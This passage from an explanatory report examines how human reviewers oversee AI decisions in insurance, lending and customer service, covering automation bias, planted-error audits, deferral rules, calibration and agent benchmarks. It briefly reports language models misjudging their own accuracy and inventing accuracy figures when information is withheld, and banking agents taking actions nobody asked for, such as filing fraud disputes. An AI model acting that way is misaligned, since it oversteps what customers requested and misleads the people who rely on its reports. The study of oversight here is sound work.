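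The paper reports its results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. A negative g means the combination did worse than what the paper compared it with.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
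| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it. But where the AI was better than the person, giving the person the final say made the results worse. Car lending may well be one of these cases, since the software in Jansen and colleagues' experiment made more profitable loans than the underwriters did.

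One study in the collection ran the same experiment on different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with help.

These scores also put limits on the catch rate. In 100 bird pictures, the AI makes 27 mistakes and the combination makes 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27, or 63%. In 100 hotel reviews, the AI makes 27 mistakes and the combination makes 31. If people corrected, say, ten of the AI's mistakes, they also spoiled 14 of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI.

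Firms often try to help reviewers by showing them the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer. Neither made a significant difference across these experiments.

The results varied widely between experiments, and the participants included doctors, students and people doing online piecework. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. A reviewer who wrongly blocks two small refunds but prevents one wrongful denial of surgery lowers the system's accuracy but does more good than harm.

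#### Reviewers who never learn the outcome

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that these experiments gave people little chance to do well. They re-analysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical participant worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never learned which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included any condition with feedback on outcomes.

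With feedback, the human and AI together did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone (g of 0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. The combination then did clearly worse without feedback (−0.31) and probably better with it (0.30). Plausibly, an explanation makes any answer more persuasive, and only people who see the outcomes learn which explanations to believe.

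None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. If feedback does explain it, reviewers in many claims departments are at a disadvantage. A lender eventually learns which approved borrowers repaid, but a claims handler who signs a wrongful denial learns of the mistake only if the customer complains and someone tells her the outcome.

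### Lenders and recruiters with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany, whose work resembles a reviewer's, to choose between applicants for loans or jobs. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the study in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

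The applicants were 528 members of the public who had done two tasks beforehand. In the lending task, each received the equivalent of €4.30, which was tripled, and decided how much to pay back. In the hiring task, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, among other facts, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

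Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. About a third chose without advice, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third from a generic one. The researchers based each professional's pay on how well an applicant they had chosen performed, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

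The warning did not make the professionals more cautious. They were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women over men. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model reversed it and also put Italians at a disadvantage. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

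Yet the professionals did not defer much to either model. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Some bad advice still influenced them, but they ignored so much good advice that most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to rely on a machine, rather than automation bias.

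The experiment left out much of what a loan officer would use. The professionals could not call an applicant or ask for another document, and some said in interviews afterwards that their value lay in judging a person's particular situation. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reviewers who have only the model's inputs than about reviewers who can investigate.

A University of Washington hiring experiment found far more deference to AI. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and four of the five were equally qualified. Names and affiliations indicated the candidates' race, and the researchers simulated the AI's advice to control how biased it was. The main result is in the title of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

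The candidates probably account for much of the difference between 90% and 55%. When four are equally good, reviewers can follow the AI without picking a worse candidate, so no single choice is a mistake. The bias appears only across many choices, so a person reviewing one shortlist cannot see it.

### Reviewers who know more than the system

Human review works better when the reviewer has facts that the model lacks. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on judges who receive algorithmic advice, describes a study of why some judges' decisions turned out better than others'. The researchers collected details from the case reports, such as whether the defendant was homeless, any aggravating circumstances and what the pretrial officer had recommended. Adding these details to a statistical model made it better at predicting what the successful judges would do, but worse at predicting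 what the other judges would do. Apparently, the successful judges had used these details, while the others had departed from the advice for reasons that did not improve their decisions.

HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, also concludes from a case study of lending that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases. This supports sending unclear applications to a person, but it gives much less reason to have a person approve the clear ones.

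An override can also do harm. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender whose system marks uncertain predictions with a yellow flag so that an employee will look harder. If the model wrongly rates an applicant as high-risk because its training data included few people like her, the employee may supply the missing context and grant the loan. But he may also overrule a favourable prediction and refuse another applicant. If he does this more often to some groups than to others, those groups would have fared better with the model alone. These scenarios are hypothetical, though the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment did bring their own preferences to their choices.

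The most encouraging result comes from debt collection. When a person sued by a creditor does not respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but a reviewer is supposed to check the creditor's papers first. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that checks the papers against each legal requirement and cites the passages it relies on. People using it made 62% fewer errors about the debt's balance when the lender wrote it off, 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment and whether the time limit for suing had passed. They also worked 24% to 34% faster.

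This experiment measured whether AI helps people find a creditor's mistakes, not whether people find the AI's mistakes. It is still relevant to the design of review because the assistant split one large judgment into small questions and showed the reviewer where to look for each answer. A claims handler could check a proposed denial the same way, by opening the policy clause and the page of the medical record that the denial is based on.

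### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias affects reviewers partly because rules of thumb take less effort than real checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects examples from recent research. Some people take fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign that an answer is accurate. Experienced programmers treat an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. A claims handler who reads a well-written summary may likewise assume that the system has read the file properly.

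Anchoring is a separate problem that affects even reviewers who think about the case. People tend to judge relative to the first answer they see, so they agree with an AI more often if they see its decision before forming their own. An adjuster who would have valued a damaged sofa at $900 may see the system's figure of $500 and settle on $600. The firm's records will show an override, but the customer has lost $300. The effect is not always strong. *Man and machine* cites one laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's.

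Reviewers' attention also fades when mistakes are rare, so the problem gets worse as the system gets more accurate. If a system gets one claim in 200 wrong and a handler reviews 40 a day, she comes across about one mistake a week, among 199 claims that needed no correction. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. According to The Parliament Magazine, the operator of the self-driving car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had been supervising it for less than 20 minutes.

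Boredom may add to the effect. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, a tiny load compared with a claims department's. They still disliked the repetition, and they reasonably doubted that their comments made any difference, since the lecturer used them to update the assistant only once. Eight people are too few to generalise from, and the study did not measure how many mistakes the tutors missed.

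Time pressure limits even a careful reviewer. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule. A manager who sets a target of 30 claims an hour gives reviewers two minutes for each, whatever the firm's policy says about independent judgment. Agreeing with the system is usually the quickest way to meet the target.

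Over time, reviewers can lose the skill that qualified them. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready she is when it fails. Employees who join after the system arrives may never acquire the skill at all. Mitchell and colleagues draw on evidence from several fields, but much of it concerns people who use AI to do a task, so it is less clear how fast a claims handler loses her judgment by reviewing the software's work.

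Incentives can discourage a reviewer who notices a mistake from correcting it. She may have to write a justification to disagree with the system, while agreeing takes one click. She can also blame the software for a mistake she approved, but not for one she made by overriding it. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When those guidelines conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company's interests first.

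Mistakes that reviewers miss can also recur in later versions of the system. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop in which poor oversight feeds into that training. If an insurer's vendor uses every approved claim as an example of a correct decision, the next model learns to repeat the mistakes in claims that handlers approved without careful review.

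### How Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches

Cigna's 1.2-second reviews are the best-known case of nominal review in insurance. The company's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which Cigna accepted the treatment claimed. If it wasn't, the system marked the claim for denial and put it in a batch for one of Cigna's doctors. According to ProPublica's 2023 investigation, the doctor could sign the whole batch electronically without opening any patient's file.

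The average of 1.2 seconds per claim could come from a doctor taking a minute to sign a batch of 50, who may not have considered any of them individually. At that speed, automation bias and anchoring matter little, because both require a reviewer who is at least considering the case. The doctors had the authority to refuse a denial, but the process gave them no information on which to base a refusal.

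Cigna disputed ProPublica's account. It described PxDx as a simple sorting tool that matches codes without using AI, and said its purpose was to speed up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments. It also said that nobody went without treatment because of the review, which took place after patients had received care. A denial after treatment is less dangerous than one that prevents an operation, but somebody still has to pay, and patients who expect to be billed may avoid their next test. Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference to the quality of the review, because a doctor who does not open the file is no better able to correct a code-matching tool's mistakes than a neural network's.

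Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They argued, among other things, that their health plans promised a decision by a doctor and that signing a batch of denials did not count as one. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The judge had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors had worked.

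How quickly the doctors signed the denials does not indicate how many were wrong. If the list of accepted diagnoses was good, most of the denials may have been right, but the doctors would have signed them just as quickly if the list had been bad.

### Remedies for poor review

The simplest protection against anchoring is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the system's answer, as handlers do in the first stage of a staged release. According to Berger and colleagues, statistically combining independent human and AI judgments has a well-documented record of beating either alone, while showing people the AI's answer and letting them choose does not. The drawback is that the reviewer has to do the whole task herself, so the firm saves little labour. An insurer could reserve the method for proposed denials above a certain value, or use it on a random tenth of claims to find out how much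 the AI's answer usually sways its staff.

Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to show reviewers arguments against the system's answer. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested an algorithm that chose which AI-written analyses to show people who were predicting incomes or whether offenders would commit another crime. The algorithm was more likely to choose an analysis supporting the AI's recommendation when the recommendation was right, and one contradicting it when the recommendation was wrong. Participants made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately. The method works only to the extent that the algorithm can predict when the recommendation is wrong, though the reviewer would be unnecessary if it could always do so.

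Modest evidence suggests that training can reduce reviewers' bias. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations. Most of the bias remained, however, and reviewers may forget the test within a couple of months.

Limiting reviewers' workload addresses the most obvious cause of review in name only, and the Cigna case is a good argument for doing so. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating overseers and teaching them to recognise their own fatigue. But the evidence is mainly about what goes wrong without workload limits, and it does not show how much time is enough. A firm can find out by giving similar reviewers different quotas and comparing how many known mistakes they catch. Extra time will help little if reviewers have nothing more to look at, as in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment,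 so they should also have access to the original documents and permission to contact the customer.

Reviewers need the authority to override the AI, and they need to know when to use it. The professionals in that study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Formal authority is not enough if reviewers believe that using it will count against them. A firm can help reassure them by asking for a short reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI, and by leaving the number of overrides out of their performance targets.

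A reviewer also needs to see that her corrections have an effect. Faas and colleagues gave the tutors a modified interface for the last weeks of their study. A filter that let the tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, and a way to share examples gave them a sense of community. The tutors still doubted that their comments mattered. The researchers attribute this doubt to the lack of any link between the comments and the assistant's behaviour. An insurer could supply that link by correcting how its system reads a policy clause and telling the handler that her correction prompted the change.

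### What a low override rate means

Firms often count how many AI decisions their reviewers change, because they already record the figure. Suppose a handler reviews 1,000 proposed decisions in a month and changes ten, an override rate of 1%. If all ten changes corrected real mistakes, the system may have made only those ten, or it may have made 100, of which she missed 90. In either case, the override rate is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors she catches, so firms can't work out either of those from the override rate alone.

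A firm can plant errors to estimate both a reviewer's catch rate and the number of mistakes the system makes. It takes some cases to which it knows the right answer, attaches a wrong proposal to each, and mixes them in with her ordinary work. The share she corrects estimates her catch rate. Dividing the number of overrides in her ordinary cases by that share estimates how many mistakes the system made in them.

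| | Attentive reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions changed, out of 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Planted errors corrected, out of 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Estimated catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| Estimated mistakes by the system | About 11 | About 100 |
| Estimated mistakes she missed | About 1 | About 90 |

The second estimate is rough because a reviewer who corrects five of 50 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 3% to 22%. The system may therefore have made as few as 46 mistakes or as many as 300. Even so, the firm now knows it cannot treat her approvals as evidence that the system works.

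Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare. Airports use the method for this purpose, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage and then telling screeners whether they spotted them. The same practice would give claims handlers the prompt feedback that their ordinary work lacks. But the firm must remove the planted cases before they affect customers, and staff who discover the tests without having been warned may feel that their employer is trying to trap them.

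The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted mistakes resemble real ones. If the firm plants denials with the wrong patient's name on them, reviewers will catch nearly all of them, and the estimate will be too high if the system's real mistakes are subtler, such as a plausible misreading of an exclusion clause. Past mistakes found through appeals or audits make better test cases than invented ones, though they leave out mistakes nobody has discovered yet.

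It is hard to test reviewers with planted mistakes when people disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of an employee who oversees a hiring system for discrimination. The vendor may have built the system to satisfy a statistical measure of fairness, while EU law judges discrimination more by context. If people can reasonably disagree about whether the system's shortlist was fair, it is hard to show that the employee was wrong to accept it, and therefore that the system influenced her unduly. A firm can still test for one kind of unfairness by giving reviewers pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's gender. The firm doesn't need to know whether either applicant should be accepted, only that both should get the same answer.

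## Whether the system can tell which cases need a person

Better reviewers help only with the cases that reach them, so exception-based operation also depends on the firm predicting, before anyone reads a case, whether a person would improve on the AI's decision.

### When a referral is worth its cost

Suppose an AI system has proposed a decision, and the firm can either let it take effect or send it to a reviewer. Let p be the chance that the AI is right, q the chance that the reviewer would be right, L the loss from a wrong decision, and r the cost of the review. If the decision takes effect, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If the reviewer takes the case, the firm pays r and still faces an expected loss of (1 − q)L from her own mistakes. It should refer the case when

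(1 − p)L > r + (1 − q)L

which is the same as q − p > r/L. Doubt about the AI's answer is therefore not enough to justify a referral. The reviewer must be more likely to be right than the AI, and the difference must be large enough to pay for her time.

Fifteen minutes of review at $25 an hour costs $6.25. If a wrong decision on a claim costs $250, r/L is 2.5%. With a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, the firm should refer any claim the AI has less than a 92.5% chance of getting right. For a $25 refund, the same review costs a quarter of the possible loss, so the threshold drops to 70%. If the reviewer is right only 85% of the time, the threshold for the $250 claim drops to 82.5%. The firm should then not refer a claim the AI has a 90% chance of getting right, because the review would cost $6.25 and make a mistake more likely.

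The result depends on whose losses the firm counts in L. An insurer that counted only its own money would put L near zero for a wrongful denial and never refer denials to a reviewer. L also usually differs between wrongful payments and wrongful denials, so the two need different thresholds. A firm can set L roughly by sorting decisions by risk instead of estimating a figure for each case. It is just as easy to get q wrong, since q has to describe the reviewer under working conditions, with the AI's answer on her screen and a queue of cases waiting.

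### From the reject option to learning to defer

The formula extends an older rule from pattern recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for a system that may reject a case instead of classifying it, and related the error rate to the share of cases rejected. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) covers the version with two possible answers. If a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, the system should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, "no" when it is below 20%, and reject the case otherwise.

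A system that follows Chow's rule only has to put each case on the correct side of the threshold, which is easier than estimating an exact probability. With a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejection. That penalty can reflect the reviewer's average error rate, but not how her accuracy varies between kinds of case. Madras and colleagues removed this limitation in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), they introduced the problem of "learning to defer", in which the loss that the system learns to minimise includes the human expert's decisions.

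Suppose an insurer's handlers are good at judging storm damage from photographs but often make mistakes adding up long invoices. A system that uses a confidence threshold sends them the invoices on which its confidence is low, even if they make more mistakes on those than the software would. A system that has learned when to defer to the handlers processes the invoices itself and sends them the photographs.

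*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains a classifier, which decides cases, together with a rejector, which hands them over to an expert. The rejector learns from samples of the expert's decisions. The firm wants to minimise the number of mistakes made by the classifier or the expert, whichever decides the case, but this number is hard to optimise directly because each case counts as simply right or wrong. The paper replaces it with a smoother measure that leads to the same best solution given enough data. Training the two parts together also lets the classifier concentrate on the cases it will keep. In the insurer's example, it could get better at invoices and neglect photographs. Later researchers extended the method to several experts, so that a system can also choose which person to send a case to.

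To use the method, a firm needs past cases for which it knows both what its staff decided and what the right answer was. Few claims departments have many of these. The information also goes out of date as staff leave or improve, and once the system stops sending invoices to staff, the insurer no longer learns how well staff would have handled those invoices.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

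Chow assumed that the system knows the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that they are usually unknown in real problems, so the system has to estimate them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best when those estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. For example, an insurer could require more confidence for a denial than for a payment.

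A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the decisions with a confidence of 90% are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups decisions into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of decisions in each. Suppose an insurer's system gives 800 claims a confidence of 95% and gets 85% of them right, and gives another 200 a confidence of 70% and gets 70% right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the calibration error is 8 points. If the insurer reviews only decisions with a confidence below 92.5%, the decisions on all 800 claims take effect without review, including 120 wrong ones. If it had known that only 85% of those decisions were right, it would have sent all 800 to a reviewer.

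Good calibration is not enough either. A system that is right on 97% of claims and gives every claim a confidence of 97% is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its mistakes from its correct decisions. The system also needs discrimination, which means giving lower confidence to the decisions it gets wrong. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give an AUROC of 0.5.

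Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. If all the confidence scores are too high but in the right order, the firm can test the system on cases with known answers and adjust the scores or the threshold. These adjustments can't separate two cases with the same score when the system is right about one and wrong about the other.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes how to choose, by testing, the confidence threshold above which a system decides a case itself. A lower threshold raises coverage, the share of cases the system decides, and normally raises risk, the error rate among those cases. The method uses one set of questions to correct the model's confidence, then picks a threshold with a statistical guarantee that allows for the limited number of test cases. The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble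 the test cases.

Some scores that seem to show a system's confidence measure something else. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) describes an agent that chose among many ways of assembling the information for a task. The probability it gave to its chosen method made almost every attempt look uncertain, whether or not the task succeeded. A firm that used this probability to decide which cases need human review would send nearly all of them to a person.

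### Language models that choose whether to escalate

The two main ways to get a confidence score from a language model are to read the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers and to ask it to state its confidence in words or as a number. *LoMASA* (2026), which presents a sales assistant that prepares quotes for business customers, uses the first method and sets its thresholds to meet a target error rate. It cites research finding that stated confidence tends to be too high. Other research has found that stated confidence works better than the probabilities in some settings, so a firm has to test both on its own cases.

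*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested whether models escalate the right decisions. Eight language models were given cases from records of real decisions, including loan applications, hotel bookings and online comments. Each model predicted the outcome, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person. The best threshold in their analysis is 1 − r/L, which matches the earlier formula when the reviewer is always right.

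The researchers first told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and recorded how often the models escalated at each level of accuracy. Then they withheld this information. If a model now escalated as often as it had when told its accuracy was 90%, they took 90% as its estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

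A model's average estimate of its own accuracy can be close to correct even when its estimates for particular tasks are far off. GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, had an average self-estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points in one condition about loans and overestimated it by 27 points in one about toxic comments. A lender that trusted the model's self-estimates because the average was accurate would send far too many of those loans to its staff.

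The models also escalated at different levels of accuracy, and neither size nor design predicted the difference. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when its accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. Replacing one model with another can therefore change how many cases reach a firm's reviewers, even if the instructions stay the same.

Instructions helped somewhat. When an error carried four times the penalty of an escalation, GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and escalating 64.7% of the time. Telling it about the penalties and letting it reason for longer raised this to 87.1%. For a small Qwen model, the two changes together raised the figure from 62.0% to 78.8%, but either one alone had almost no effect.

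After further training on worked examples, the Qwen model chose correctly almost every time, even on a kind of decision it had not seen in training. It did this by reading the likely accuracy from the prompt and doing a short calculation. When the researchers removed that information, the model made up accuracy figures, and its score fell to about 84%. The training taught the model to apply the referral rule, which ordinary code can do just as well, but not to recognise its own mistakes.

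The loan test measures accuracy by agreement with what the lender did, so a model that repeated a lender's unfair refusals would be scored as correct. A bank that calibrates its confidence scores against its own past decisions has the same problem.

### Agents that repeat the same task

An AI agent takes many steps and can go wrong at any of them, so a single confidence score has to account for more possible errors. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, an agent deals with a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and follows the company's policy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks. They repeated each task to check whether an agent that succeeded once would succeed again.

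Rabanser and colleagues found that AI agents often did not get the same result when they repeated a task. Their measure of consistency gives each task the score (2s − 1)², where s is the share of attempts that succeed, and averages the scores over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds at a task scores 1, as does one that always fails, while one that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36. Two years of better models had brought only small gains in overall reliability, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. In a refund department, an inconsistent agent can give different answers to two customers with the same complaint.

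Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Princeton's results page for an OpenAI model, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, reports an accuracy of 79.5% and a calibration score of 0.89, which corresponds to an average gap of 11 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The AUROC is 0.72, meaning that a random success has higher confidence than a random failure in about 72% of pairs. An older table in Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists AUROCs from 0.42 to 0.75 for 13 agents, five of them below 0.5. All these figures are rough because there are only 26 tasks.

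The agents in this test rated their confidence after finishing the task. By then, an agent may already have sent the customer's refund, so the score can trigger human review in time only if the firm holds the payment. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common type of violation, and ordinary software can catch many of them by recalculating the amount, whatever the agent's confidence.

#### Scores in banking

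Banking support is much harder for agents than airline support. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 97 tasks for an imaginary bank with 698 policy and product documents. A typical task requires information from about 19 documents and nine or ten actions. In one, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the bank's rules and the card's recent transactions mean that the agent must cancel it instead. Even when agents were given the right documents, the best success rate was about 40%.

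Sierra, which developed the benchmark and also sells customer-service agents, reports later results in *τ-knowledge* (2026). The most recent scores are in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which tests models independently but gives no figure for repeated success. CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard* provides a comparison outside banking, with results for in-car assistants.

| Test | Model | Success on one attempt | Success on every attempt |
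|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, at launch in March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% of four |
| Banking, Sierra's update | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% of four |
| Banking, Artificial Analysis | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | No figure |
| Car assistant, CAR-bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% of three |

In the Artificial Analysis results, Grok 4.6 scored 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 50.5%, which means three companies' models scored almost the same. The single-attempt score has roughly doubled since March, though the test settings may differ. Even so, a bank that let any of these agents resolve such requests alone would get about half of them wrong.

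The repeated results give some support to exception-based operation. If GPT-5.5 had the same 37.4% chance of success on every task, it would succeed four times in a row only about 2% of the time. It actually did so 20.6% of the time, so it must succeed reliably on some tasks and rarely on others. A firm that can identify the difficult types of task can send them to a person by rule, without relying on the agent's confidence.

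*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) measures whether an agent can complete ten different tasks of the same type, which is closer to the work of a claims department than repeating one task. The chance of completing all ten was 69.4% for ordering from a catalogue and 55.0% for creating forms. It was zero for every category in which the agent had to read or calculate a value on the screen.

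Agents are worse at recognising when they should not act than at completing basic tasks. In CAR-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on all three attempts at 80% of the basic tasks, 48% of those testing whether it made things up, and 46% of those with ambiguous requests. Sierra reports that many models in its banking test do what the customer wants and then take an action nobody asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute when replacing a card. A rule requiring approval for any action the customer did not request would catch these additions if the firm keeps a reliable record of the request.

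#### What the benchmarks leave out

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found more stable behaviour. It ran 100 complaint scenarios five times with each of three models, and the scores for how justly the agents treated customers varied little. This does not contradict Rabanser and colleagues, because average scores can stay level while individual customers get different results.

An agent's performance depends on its design as well as the model inside it. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), agents designed by human experts passed 82.2% of customer-service tasks. Agents built by AI models averaged 72.8% in retail but 5.9% in banking, where the rules contain 2,969 facts, compared with 85 in the rules for the airline tasks. A model's published score is therefore a poor guide to how a particular firm's agent will perform.

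Real customers may also behave differently from simulated ones, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes in such tests. A bank would learn more by running its agent on past conversations and having experienced staff judge the results.

### Full review and exceptions compared

An invented example shows how the catch rate and the capture rate work together. A firm makes 10,000 AI decisions, of which 300 are wrong. Under per-decision review, reviewers spend five minutes on each decision, correct 40% of the wrong ones, and mistakenly overturn 1% of the right ones. Under exception-based operation, triggers flag 1,000 decisions, and reviewers spend 15 minutes on each. Of these, they correct 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturn 1% of the right ones.

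| Arrangement | Hours of review | Errors nobody saw | Errors reviewers missed | Right decisions overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review, 40% catch rate | 833 | 0 | 180 | 97 | 277 |
| Full review, 80% catch rate | 833 | 0 | 60 | 97 | 157 |
| Exceptions, 60% capture rate | 250 | 120 | 36 | 8 | 164 |
| Exceptions, 20% capture rate | 250 | 240 | 12 | 9 | 261 |

With a catch rate of 40%, full review takes 833 hours and reduces the 300 errors by only 23, because the reviewers add 97 errors of their own. Exception-based operation with a 60% capture rate leaves 113 fewer wrong decisions and takes less than a third of the time. If full review also caught 80%, it would leave slightly fewer errors than exception-based operation, but reviewers would probably need more than five minutes per case to do that. At 15 minutes each, full review would take 2,500 hours.

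The general formula for the number of wrong decisions left is

W(1 − ab) + f(F − aW)

where W is the number of wrong AI decisions, F the number of decisions reviewers see, a the capture rate, b the catch rate, and f the share of right decisions that reviewers overturn. Under full review, a is 1. In the example, exception-based operation beats the weaker version of full review once its capture rate is above about 14%, hardly better than the 10% it would get by flagging cases at random. To beat the stronger version, it needs a capture rate of more than 63%.

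A 60% capture rate may be optimistic. Suppose the firm flags the 10% of decisions with the lowest confidence, and the confidence scores of right and wrong decisions follow bell curves of equal width. GPT-5.5's AUROC of 0.72 would then give a capture rate of about 31%, leaving around 235 wrong decisions. Reaching 60% would take an AUROC of about 0.88. How well confidence scores work on airline tasks may not carry over to insurance claims, but the calculation suggests that a firm should also use triggers based on the type of decision and its consequences.

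The choice between the two arrangements therefore depends on two numbers that most firms have never measured: the share of wrong decisions that the triggers send to a person (the capture rate) and the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch among those they see (the catch rate). A firm that knows its reviewers miss most errors cannot conclude that reviewing only exceptions would be better, because its triggers may miss even more. Excellent triggers also help little if reviewers approve whatever reaches them. With a capture rate of 60% and a catch rate of 40%, the firm in the example would still have about 236 wrong decisions.

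### Errors that triggers miss

Some wrong decisions come with high confidence. A model that misinterprets an exclusion in an insurance policy may repeat the error on every claim without any sign of uncertainty. Some firms might ask the model the same question several times and refer cases where the answers differ to a person, but this won't catch a clause that the model misreads the same way each time.

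Errors can also be concentrated in one group of customers while the overall figures look sound. Suppose a retailer's system assigns 90% confidence to its decision on every complaint and is right 90% of the time. Nine-tenths of the complaints are in German and the rest are in Turkish. The system gets 94% of the German complaints right but only 54% of the Turkish ones. If a person reviews only decisions with confidence below 85%, none will be reviewed, and 46% of the Turkish complaints will be decided wrongly. The retailer can find this problem by checking calibration separately for each language, provided it records the language and has enough complaints in each.

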